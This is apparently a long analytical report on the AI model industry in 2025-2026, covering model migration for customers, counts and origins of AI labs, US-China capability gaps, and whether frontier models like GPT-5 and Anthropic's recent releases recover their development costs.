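Customers can switch models by changing a name in their code, but finding out whether the new model works can take weeks. Switching can make a program slower, more expensive or more likely to fail even if the rest of the code stays the same, according to Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*. Vercel advises customers to try a new model on typical requests, or on a copy of their live traffic, before relying on it.

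GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, sets out a careful approach in its *Model Migration Process*. Each product team tests a new model on its own features, then introduces it behind a switch so that the team can turn it off. The team watches the results, makes adjustments, removes the switch and updates the documentation. A company that did this for every flagship from the seven labs on Segreto's list would have started again every eight days in the first half of 2026. Even following one lab would be hard, as OpenAI released five models in the nine weeks between 3 March and 5 May, by the dates in SoftwareSeni's *The model release treadmill*.

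In practice, customers skip releases. Suresh Vasudevan, chief executive of the start-up Clockwork Systems, told CNBC that the company might test only five of ten models it wanted to compare for a task, because testing uses scarce computing power. Shagun Ohri, who runs the software company Thundercat, told Mint that the company asks what is materially better in each release and whether that improves its own work.

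Others run several models so that they don't depend on one. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data use at least three, and the share using more than six has nearly doubled. Companies add models faster than they retire them, so they have more to maintain, but they also have something to fall back on when a service fails. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra came out (Tauschek and Wong, 2026, *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*).

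Customers can't skip releases indefinitely, because labs withdraw old models. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave programmers three months' notice before withdrawing the GPT-4.5 preview in July 2025, less than five months after its release. GitLab aims to finish replacing a model two to four weeks before the lab's deadline, so 60 days' notice would leave it 32 to 46 days to make the switch. By Vercel's measure, the replacement could be past its peak by then.

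Withdrawing a model can also annoy people who liked it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT's menu and used a router, software that picks a model for each question. Users objected (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*), and OpenAI soon gave paying users GPT-4o back.

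## How many labs are there, and where do new ones come from?

By early 2025, more than 160 organisations had published a large AI model. Most had released only one or two, and very few were competing to build the best model.

The number of labs depends on what counts as a lab. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) includes every publisher in a Stanford University catalogue of foundation models, the large general models that other developers adapt. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) includes developers with a general-purpose model on OpenRouter. *Measured from the feed* (2026) covers labs that sell their own video generators, and *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers developers whose models have scores on finance-related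 tests. Epoch AI's list is much stricter, with only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

| What an organisation must have done | Who counted | Date | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a foundation model | Cebrian and colleagues | Early 2025 | More than 160 |
| Offered a general-purpose model on OpenRouter | Kauk | November 2026 | 33 |
| Trained and sold a video-generation model | *Measured from the feed* | 2024 to late 2026 | 27 |
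| Made a model with scores on finance-related tests | *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* | June 2026 | 25 |
| Trained a model above 10^25 FLOP | Epoch AI | Mid-2025 | 12 |
| Scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | 6 |

### The long tail

Cebrian and colleagues studied 418 models released between January 2018 and February 2025. Before 2021, no more than two organisations a year released their first model, but 95 did so in 2023. Eight organisations made just over half of the models, and more than a hundred others made the remaining 203.

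Some of the 2023 surge may come from better record-keeping, since Stanford introduced its catalogue that year. Fewer newcomers seem to have appeared in 2024, when the total number of producers rose by about 40, from just over 110 to just over 150. One caption in the study gives more than 180 companies active in 2023, but that can't be right if only about 110 had ever released a model, so the figure is probably the number of models released that year.

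The number of small developers has kept growing. *Models Table*, a catalogue that one researcher maintains, listed more than 800 large language models by June 2026, many from little-known organisations.

### Labs with something to sell

Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena in Germany, asked general-purpose language models on OpenRouter the same question about AI risk. The final list had 241 models from 33 developers, of which 17 were American, 13 Chinese and 3 from elsewhere. OpenRouter's catalogue had 452 entries on 5 November 2026. Kauk removed 108 that were duplicates or otherwise not separate models, including 73 "batch" versions of models already listed. Kauk then removed 95 more, mostly specialised models for jobs such as coding, role-play or making images, and eight that lacked usable answers or a known home region. Half of the 241 models had joined OpenRouter since 5 March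 2026.

The other counts at this level are close to Kauk's. *Measured from the feed* found 27 labs under its strict rule, and between 24 and 34 under variations such as leaving out discontinued products or including research previews. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their models' training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That number leaves out companies that had already complied.

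These lists only partly overlap. Kauk's list excludes companies that make only video generators and companies that offer their models only in their own apps. The number of labs with a commercial model of any kind must therefore be higher than 33, though nobody has combined all the lists.

### Labs that train the largest models

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list of those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP come from seven American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three Chinese ones (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

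Epoch AI's page still showed this list in late November 2026, so there is no reliable current number. The number is probably higher than 12. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all absent in mid-2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is now only just below the threshold. If all three have crossed it, the total would be 15. Their strong benchmark scores don't show that they have, because better algorithms let a newer model match an older one with less compute. Epoch AI may also have missed some smaller labs, because it thoroughly searched the releases of seven companies known to have enough chips but looked only briefly at most others.

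Even fewer labs had reached 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's SB 53 applies. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 guide to the bill, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have trained such a model. Epoch AI's list has two models with estimates above that level, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but it labels the Claude estimate speculative. The guide puts the cost of one such training run in the high tens of millions of dollars, which is too much for most young start-ups.

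### Where the labs are

The United States accounts for 53% of notable models in 2025, 52% of developers on OpenRouter and 51% of the models in the Stanford catalogue. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. It can count some models twice because it assigns each model to every country where one of the model's authors works.

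China's share varies more. China accounted for about an eighth of the models in the Stanford catalogue, just under a third of the notable models in 2025, and nearly two-fifths of the developers on OpenRouter in November 2026. The catalogue has no location for 79 of its models, so it may understate China's earlier share, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the share has grown.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that America has three frontier champions while China has dozens of strong companies that take turns in the lead. Kauk's count is lower, at 13, but many Chinese companies can produce a strong model. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* counts nine that released models at or near the frontier in April 2026 alone. Some were specialist AI companies, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Others were large firms that had made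 their money in other businesses, including the online retailer Alibaba, the games and messaging company Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi. Zhipu trained its GLM-5.1 on 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, so a Chinese lab doesn't necessarily need American hardware.

Europe has far fewer labs. Mistral is the only European company on Epoch AI's 10^25 list, and Europe produced two notable models in 2025. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded open model.

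Several governments have decided they want their own models. The Saudi state owns most of Aramco, which is on the 10^25 list. In September 2026 Abu Dhabi released its K2 Horizon models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. South Korea's government started a contest in 2025 in which five teams competed for state-funded chips and data, with judges eliminating some during the contest. One team, LG AI Research, made four of the country's notable models that year. Japan has subsidised computing for its developers since 2024 through a programme called GENIAC. In China, the state-owned operator China Telecom trains its own Xing models.

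None of these efforts had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index in July 2026. Public money can evidently produce a respectable national model, which may be enough for a government that wants one that works well in the local language and that no foreign company can switch off.

### How a new lab gets started

Many well-known labs began when researchers left a bigger one. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Founders like these know which experiments worked and which failed at their old labs, including many that were never published. Their reputations also help them raise money.

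Most new AI companies don't train large models. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports 1,953 newly funded American AI companies in 2025, about twenty times the number of first-time model producers that Cebrian and colleagues found worldwide in 2023. Nearly all of the 1,953 must be building on models that other companies trained.

A new lab can rent chips instead of buying them. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. But cloud companies need much of the rest for their own products, and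 ownership is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. A new lab may end up renting from a competitor, since Google and Microsoft both train their own models.

Published methods save newcomers some trial and error, though the most successful labs publish the least. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open for only four, according to Stanford HAI. Cebrian and colleagues found that around two-fifths of new models come without a parameter count. Newcomers therefore depend on the few organisations that explain their work in detail, such as DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. The institute's OLMo 3.1 Think has 32 billion parameters and does about as well on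 several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data, which a small team can learn to do.

### Starting from somebody else's model

The cheapest way to start a lab is to download an open-weight model and train it further. *Thomson* (2026) describes doing this for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or institution controls itself. The additional training for the larger of its two main models took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, equivalent to running 256 chips for two weeks. At $5 per chip-hour, well above the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, that would cost about $440,000, plus salaries and failed experiments. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used roughly a thousand times as much compute.

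Smaller changes cost even less. Before the main models, the *Thomson* team made a model called Snowdon-1.1-Small by retraining an existing one to follow different values. The calculation multiplies the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the program actually used:

16 × 10,674 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.30 ≈ 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP

The run took three hours on 16 chips. Including a short trial beforehand, the job used 49.4 chip-hours, or about $250 at $5 per chip-hour.

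Cognition, the American company behind the coding agent Devin, used this approach for its programming model SWE-2.1. Moonshot had already pre-trained a base model, which is the most expensive part, and Cognition trained it further for programming. Moonshot's models are large (Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters), and pre-training one that size would be a huge undertaking for a company whose main business is software.

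Whether this makes Cognition a lab depends on the counting rule. Cebrian and colleagues would add it as a new producer if SWE-2.1 appeared in their catalogue. Kauk's rules would exclude the model because it is specialised for coding, and Epoch AI's 10^25 list doesn't count new releases built on an existing base. Under the EU's guidelines, Cognition would be responsible for a new model only if its own training used more than a third as much compute as Moonshot's.

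Having its own model makes Cognition less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell rival coding agents. But Moonshot, which supplies the base for that model, is also a competitor, because it sells its own programming model, Kimi K2.7 Code. If Moonshot stopped publishing new weights, Cognition could keep using those it has already downloaded but would need another base for its next model. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, also built its model on a Chinese open-weight base, which makes it much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

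A lab that starts from an open-weight model also starts behind the leaders. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Good post-training can close some of that gap. DeepSeek's August update to V4 Pro raised the model's ECI score by 5.9 points, about five months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year. An outside company might gain less, because DeepSeek knew its own base model well.

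### Is the frontier spreading or narrowing?

Stanford HAI concludes that the most capable systems increasingly come from a few organisations. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95 notable models in 2025. But by July 2026 six labs, two of them Chinese, were close to the top of the Intelligence Index, more than in earlier years. The best way to judge whether the lead is concentrating or spreading is to look at how far behind the other labs are.

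Many reports give the gap between the best American and Chinese models as a percentage. Stanford HAI declared the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October, but it appeared in China Daily, a state-run newspaper with an interest in reporting good news. Seven weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, a gap of 28%. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in the meantime, but one release can hardly explain a ninefold difference.

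Percentages like these depend on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary on an index such as the ECI. A model that scores 150 is 6% behind one that scores 160, but subtracting 100 from every score would put the same model 17% behind.

A gap in months is easier to interpret. To measure it, testers find when a leading lab first released a model as good as the follower's. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older, although it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. CAISI also said the gap was widening. The Decoder notes that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that Artificial Analysis's independent index shows a fairly steady gap.

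The UK's AI Security Institute rated the same model more favourably. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute put V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had put the gap at six to ten months. The two agencies used different tests, and a lab can be much further behind in one subject than in another.

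The gap in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. A model that is 8 points behind on the ECI is seven months behind if the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, but less than five months behind if it has been gaining 20. If the frontier sped up in 2026, the gap in months could shrink while the gap in points stayed the same. That may explain part of the UK institute's result.

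The gap also moves with each release. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard on the website Arena. scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it came third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published itself, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. By late November, after new American releases, Ahmed thought that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

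Across the estimates given in months, the best Chinese models were between four and nine months behind the leaders throughout 2026, with no clear trend. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind, but American commentators keep describing China as catching up or even winning. Qian thinks people mistake single impressive examples for the whole picture.

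The followers have fewer resources. Ahmed says Chinese labs are held back by American export controls on chips, domestic chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. A lab that relies on distillation could fall further behind if the leaders manage to block access to their models' outputs, though nobody outside the labs knows how much any of them relies on it. Chinese companies also have less revenue to reinvest. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

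### Who has stopped

Some companies have left the race for large models. Inflection trained two of the models on Epoch AI's 10^25 list, but stopped competing at the frontier after Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. In China, investors once spoke of "six tigers", a group of promising AI start-ups: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, 01.AI and Baichuan. Of these, 01.AI restructured in 2025 and Baichuan turned to healthcare, according to the personal blog youngju.dev (2026). The blog isn't a strong source, since its list of current flagships in May 2026 was several versions out of date. In video, companies discontinued two major products in 2026, and *Measured from the feed* assumes that only 20 of its 27 labs will keep training new models through 2030.

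Leaving isn't always permanent. Meta was back among the leading labs by July 2026, after its year without a major release.

Universities have pulled back the most. Tsinghua and Stanford have each contributed to 26 notable models since 2014, twice as many as Anthropic, but Epoch AI found only one notable model from academia alone in 2025, against 87 from companies. Universities now mostly take part by working with companies, and five of that year's notable models were joint projects of this kind.

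## Does a model earn back its cost before it is replaced?

Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and those that can have only months to earn the money back before a successor or a rival takes the customers. Whether the pace is financially sustainable therefore depends on how much gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of running its models for customers) a lab makes in that time. OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to have fallen well short of repaying its development cost. The accounts Anthropic published before its stock-market listing in November 2026 suggest that its latest models can repay theirs.

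### What a large lab pays for

Computing is a lab's largest cost, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu. Labs use it for research experiments, some of which fail, as well as for final training runs and inference. Staff are another large cost, and labs pay much of it in shares. Labs also buy training data, advertise, and pay commission to the cloud companies that resell their models.

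*Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. Of that, $8.3 billion went on computing for research and training, $4.6 billion on staff, about $1 billion on data, and the rest on networking equipment, offices and administration. Running the models for users cost about $8.8 billion more.

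Anthropic spent $9.9 billion, or 57% of its operating expenses, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). In the first half of the year, it spent $8.95 billion on computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, at most $640 million to free access, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and the staff's own use of Claude.

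Anthropic doesn't separate the cost of experiments from that of final training runs, so outsiders can't tell what any one of its models cost. Staff use of Claude has also become a large expense. At customer prices, it first exceeded Anthropic's monthly wage bill, excluding stock pay, in April 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

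### How long a model has to last

If a model cost C to develop and earns a gross profit of m each month, it has to last C/m months to earn back its cost. A hypothetical model that cost $1 billion and earns a gross profit of $150 million a month would need 1,000/150, or about 6.7 months. If the lab replaced it after four months, the model would have earned $600 million, or 60% of its cost.

This assumes that the model earns the same amount every month until the lab withdraws it, but customers often start leaving sooner. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a model's share of traffic halves in about six weeks. If the hypothetical model's profit fell that fast from the start, the model would earn only about $300 million in total, however long the lab kept it on sale. Vercel's customers switch more readily than most, so this is close to a worst case.

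The finances improve a great deal when several releases share a base model. Suppose the base model and the research behind it cost $900 million, each round of post-training costs $100 million, and each release earns $150 million a month for four months before the next one replaces it. A single release would fall $400 million short of covering these costs, while two releases would cover them with $100 million left over.

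| Releases from one base (hypothetical) | Total cost | Total gross profit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 billion | $0.6 billion | 60% |
| 2 | $1.1 billion | $1.2 billion | 109% |
| 3 | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion | 150% |

A lab that charged the full cost of the base model to the first release would record a heavy loss on that release, then earn six times the cost of each of the next two. Neither result fairly measures a single model, so it makes more sense to judge the family as a whole. Here the first two releases together break even after 7.3 months, although each lasts only four.

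The advantage depends on cheap updates. If post-training cost $600 million per update in this example, each update would only break even, and the lab would never recover the cost of the base model. Labs rely more on reinforcement learning than they did before 2024, so the cost of an update may be rising.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a lab can make money on every model and still lose money as a company. He made this argument to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example, in which a lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. But in 2024 the lab also trains the next model, which costs about ten times as much.

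| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Every model in the table that has gone on sale earned twice what it cost, yet the company's losses grow each year. If a model that cost C brings in r × C and the next one costs g × C, the company's profit for the year is (r − g) × C, which is a loss whenever g is greater than r. On this view the losses are a choice, because if training costs stopped rising, the company would have a year with $20 billion of revenue and a $10 billion training bill.

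The example is deliberately simple and leaves out the cost of inference. Revenue of twice the training cost covers that cost only if the lab keeps at least half of each dollar after paying to serve customers. In the first half of 2025, just before the interview, Anthropic kept 12 cents, according to Tom's Hardware. At that margin, $200 million of revenue leaves $24 million towards a $100 million model. A year later Anthropic was keeping 85 cents, which would leave $170 million. Amodei's argument therefore fits Anthropic in 2026 much better than it did when he made it.

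An objection that is harder to answer is that a lab may not be able to stop training new models. If it skipped the next one, rivals and open-weight developers would catch up with its current model and take its customers. In that case, part of the next model's cost is a cost of keeping today's revenue, and leaving it out makes the current model look more profitable than it is.

Model versions released in the six months to 30 September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis of the company's prospectus by the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. Ordinary software companies can sell a product for years after developing it. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 would fall from about 85% to 55.5% if half of its R&D were counted as a direct cost, and to about 26% if all of it were.

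Models keep earning for a while after newer versions come out, so their working life is somewhat longer than the gap between releases. In July 2026, businesses that pay through the company Ramp spent 6.9% of their Anthropic budget on Claude Opus 4.6, which was at least two versions old, and only 1.7% on its successor, Opus 4.7. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) lists ten models. Five of them, with about 19% of the spending, already had a newer version in the same line before Opus 5 came out late in the month.

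### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't report profits for single models, so they counted all the company's revenue and costs from GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. They estimated these figures from press reports and OpenAI's statements, and raised their estimate of inference costs in March 2026 after getting new information.

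| OpenAI while GPT-5 was its flagship | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference, including free users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | about $2 billion |
| Staff who ran and sold the products | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion |
| Result before R&D | about zero |
| R&D in the four months before launch | about $5 billion |

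OpenAI therefore recovered about 40% of the $5 billion. At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover the full amount, but it was replaced after four. This estimate also doesn't subtract the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft under an old agreement, which came to about $1.2 billion over the period.

The weakest assumption is the cost of development. Sevilla and colleagues counted OpenAI's whole R&D budget from the release of its o3 model in April until GPT-5's launch as GPT-5's development cost. This probably leaves out some of the cost, since work on earlier reasoning models also contributed to GPT-5, but it includes research that will help later models and work on unrelated products. They admit that there is no clean way to divide the budget.

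OpenAI spent between 40% and 50% of its 2025 inference budget on free users. One could reasonably count that as advertising, and leaving it out would raise GPT-5's gross profit to between $3.6 billion and $4 billion, still less than $5 billion. OpenAI's direct cost of revenue for 2025 was also lower than the study assumed, at $7.5 billion according to TechSpot. Using that figure would raise the gross profit to about $2.6 billion, which doesn't change the answer.

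Adding GPT-5.2 helps only a little. By early March 2026 the two generations had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against development costs of more than $7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues thought the models might break even after three more months. At February's rate of $700 million a month, closing the $3 billion gap would take more than four months, and by then OpenAI had already released successors with their own development costs.

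The study doesn't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because a model can attract customers and investors who pay for the next one. It compares OpenAI to Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. OpenAI had operating losses of about $30 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, and OpenAI's come from documents it showed investors. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) report the main figures.

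| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |

OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss and Anthropic's $567 million loss, which some reports compare, are calculated differently. OpenAI's figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's includes stock pay and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding those two items, Anthropic made a profit.

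The revenue figures don't match exactly either, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Anthropic counts the commission cloud companies keep as a marketing expense, so its revenue includes money it never receives.

An operating loss is also different from cash spent. In the first quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but used only $3.7 billion in cash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Stock pay made up $2.3 billion of the difference. Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion is also misleading, because most of it reflects the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

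Anthropic's accounts allow a rough version of the GPT-5 calculation. OnlyCFO's margins imply that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026. The models it released between April and September brought in at least $13.6 billion in the third quarter. In the first half, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partners' commission and marketing. If that rate held in the third quarter, the new models earned about $9 billion after those costs and would repay the first half's R&D in a little over three months.

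That margin may be too high, because customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply and it bought $5 billion of extra computing at short notice, at much higher prices. If all of that went on serving these customers, on top of the usual costs, repayment would take about seven months. The true time is probably between the two estimates, and even seven months is shorter than GPT-5's ten.

Part of the gap between the companies comes from Anthropic spending little on free users. Anthropic also buys most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so its revenue rose much faster than its costs when demand jumped in early 2026. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that each megawatt of computing costs roughly $10 million to $15 million and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one. Patel said OpenAI once lost money serving GPT-4 but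 now also earns well above its computing costs.

Frequent releases reduce these margins. Price cuts on new model versions and discounts in customer contracts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Its growth also slowed from its second-quarter rate of 144%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for products such as Claude Code is nearing saturation.

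Forecasts in this industry have been wrong in both directions. In November 2025 Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, according to Fortune (2025). It reported its first operating profit, of $974 million, for the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss for the third. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thinks it could return to profit for a quarter or two before losing money again, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

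### The listing and the commitments behind it

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first sale of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

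Almost all of the money was for the company, because existing shareholders were selling only 3% of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier.

Another $26 billion came from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Several of these companies supply Anthropic with chips or rent computing to it, so some of their investment will come back as sales.

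Anthropic already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it had hardly touched the money from earlier investors. It wanted more money because it has committed to about $895 billion in purchases, nearly all for computing. Roughly $70 billion of that falls due within a year and $447.5 billion before December 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of about $40 billion a year.

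In that quarter, computing cost 58% of Anthropic's revenue. To keep that ratio if computing cost $105 billion a year, it would need about $180 billion in annual revenue, compared with $68 billion at its third-quarter pace. Its revenue grew faster than that in 2026, so the target isn't absurd. But *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many customers can cut their spending at any time, and that five of them provide about a quarter of the revenue.

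In February 2026, Amodei said that even a slight miscalculation could sink Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The company's plans were then modest compared with those of the big technology companies. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by autumn 2026.

### If investors stopped paying

OpenAI would have to change the most. In the third quarter, its adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion and its revenue was $10 billion. If its gross margin was still the 39% it reported for the first quarter, serving users cost about $6 billion and everything else cost nearly $15 billion. To break even without raising prices or finding new revenue, OpenAI would have to cut that $15 billion by almost three-quarters.

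OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities early in the year. That would last nearly five years at the first quarter's rate of spending, or about 20 months at the third quarter's rate of loss, if all of that loss were cash.

Work on new base models and the large experiments behind them would probably slow first, because a lab pays for them long before they earn anything. Hiring would slow as well. Post-trained updates and smaller versions cost much less and bring in money sooner, so OpenAI could keep releasing those. The number of launches might stay steady for a year or more while progress on the underlying models slowed.

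OpenAI could also limit free use, stop cutting prices or sell more advertising. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any new users. Even the top of that range would cover only about a third of the current losses.

Anthropic could carry on for longer, since its business roughly pays for itself and it has more than $200 billion to draw on after the listing. It would be in trouble if its revenue stopped growing, because it can't easily reduce its computing bill. It can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But its contracts with Google and Amazon, each worth more than $110 billion, require it to pay a minimum even if it doesn't use the chips, and it can leave them only if the supplier seriously breaches the terms.

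Training fewer models would therefore save Anthropic little money at first. Because the chips are already paid for, it would have good reason to keep using them, either to train more models or to sell access to existing ones at lower prices.

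## Can the new labs survive?

OpenAI and Anthropic could keep operating for a good while on the cash they already hold. Most new labs have little or no revenue, so they last only until investors stop funding them or a larger company hires their staff. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in many neolabs, counts more than 40 of them, which have raised about $40 billion in total so far.

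### How much money, and on what terms

Nearly all of that money is recent. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Radical Ventures, which has an interest in making the boom look big, estimates that neolabs raised about seven times as much, $37 billion, in a single year. The Economist found 29 neolabs that had started within two years and together raised $23 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35% of them, so ten at most, had released anything commercial.

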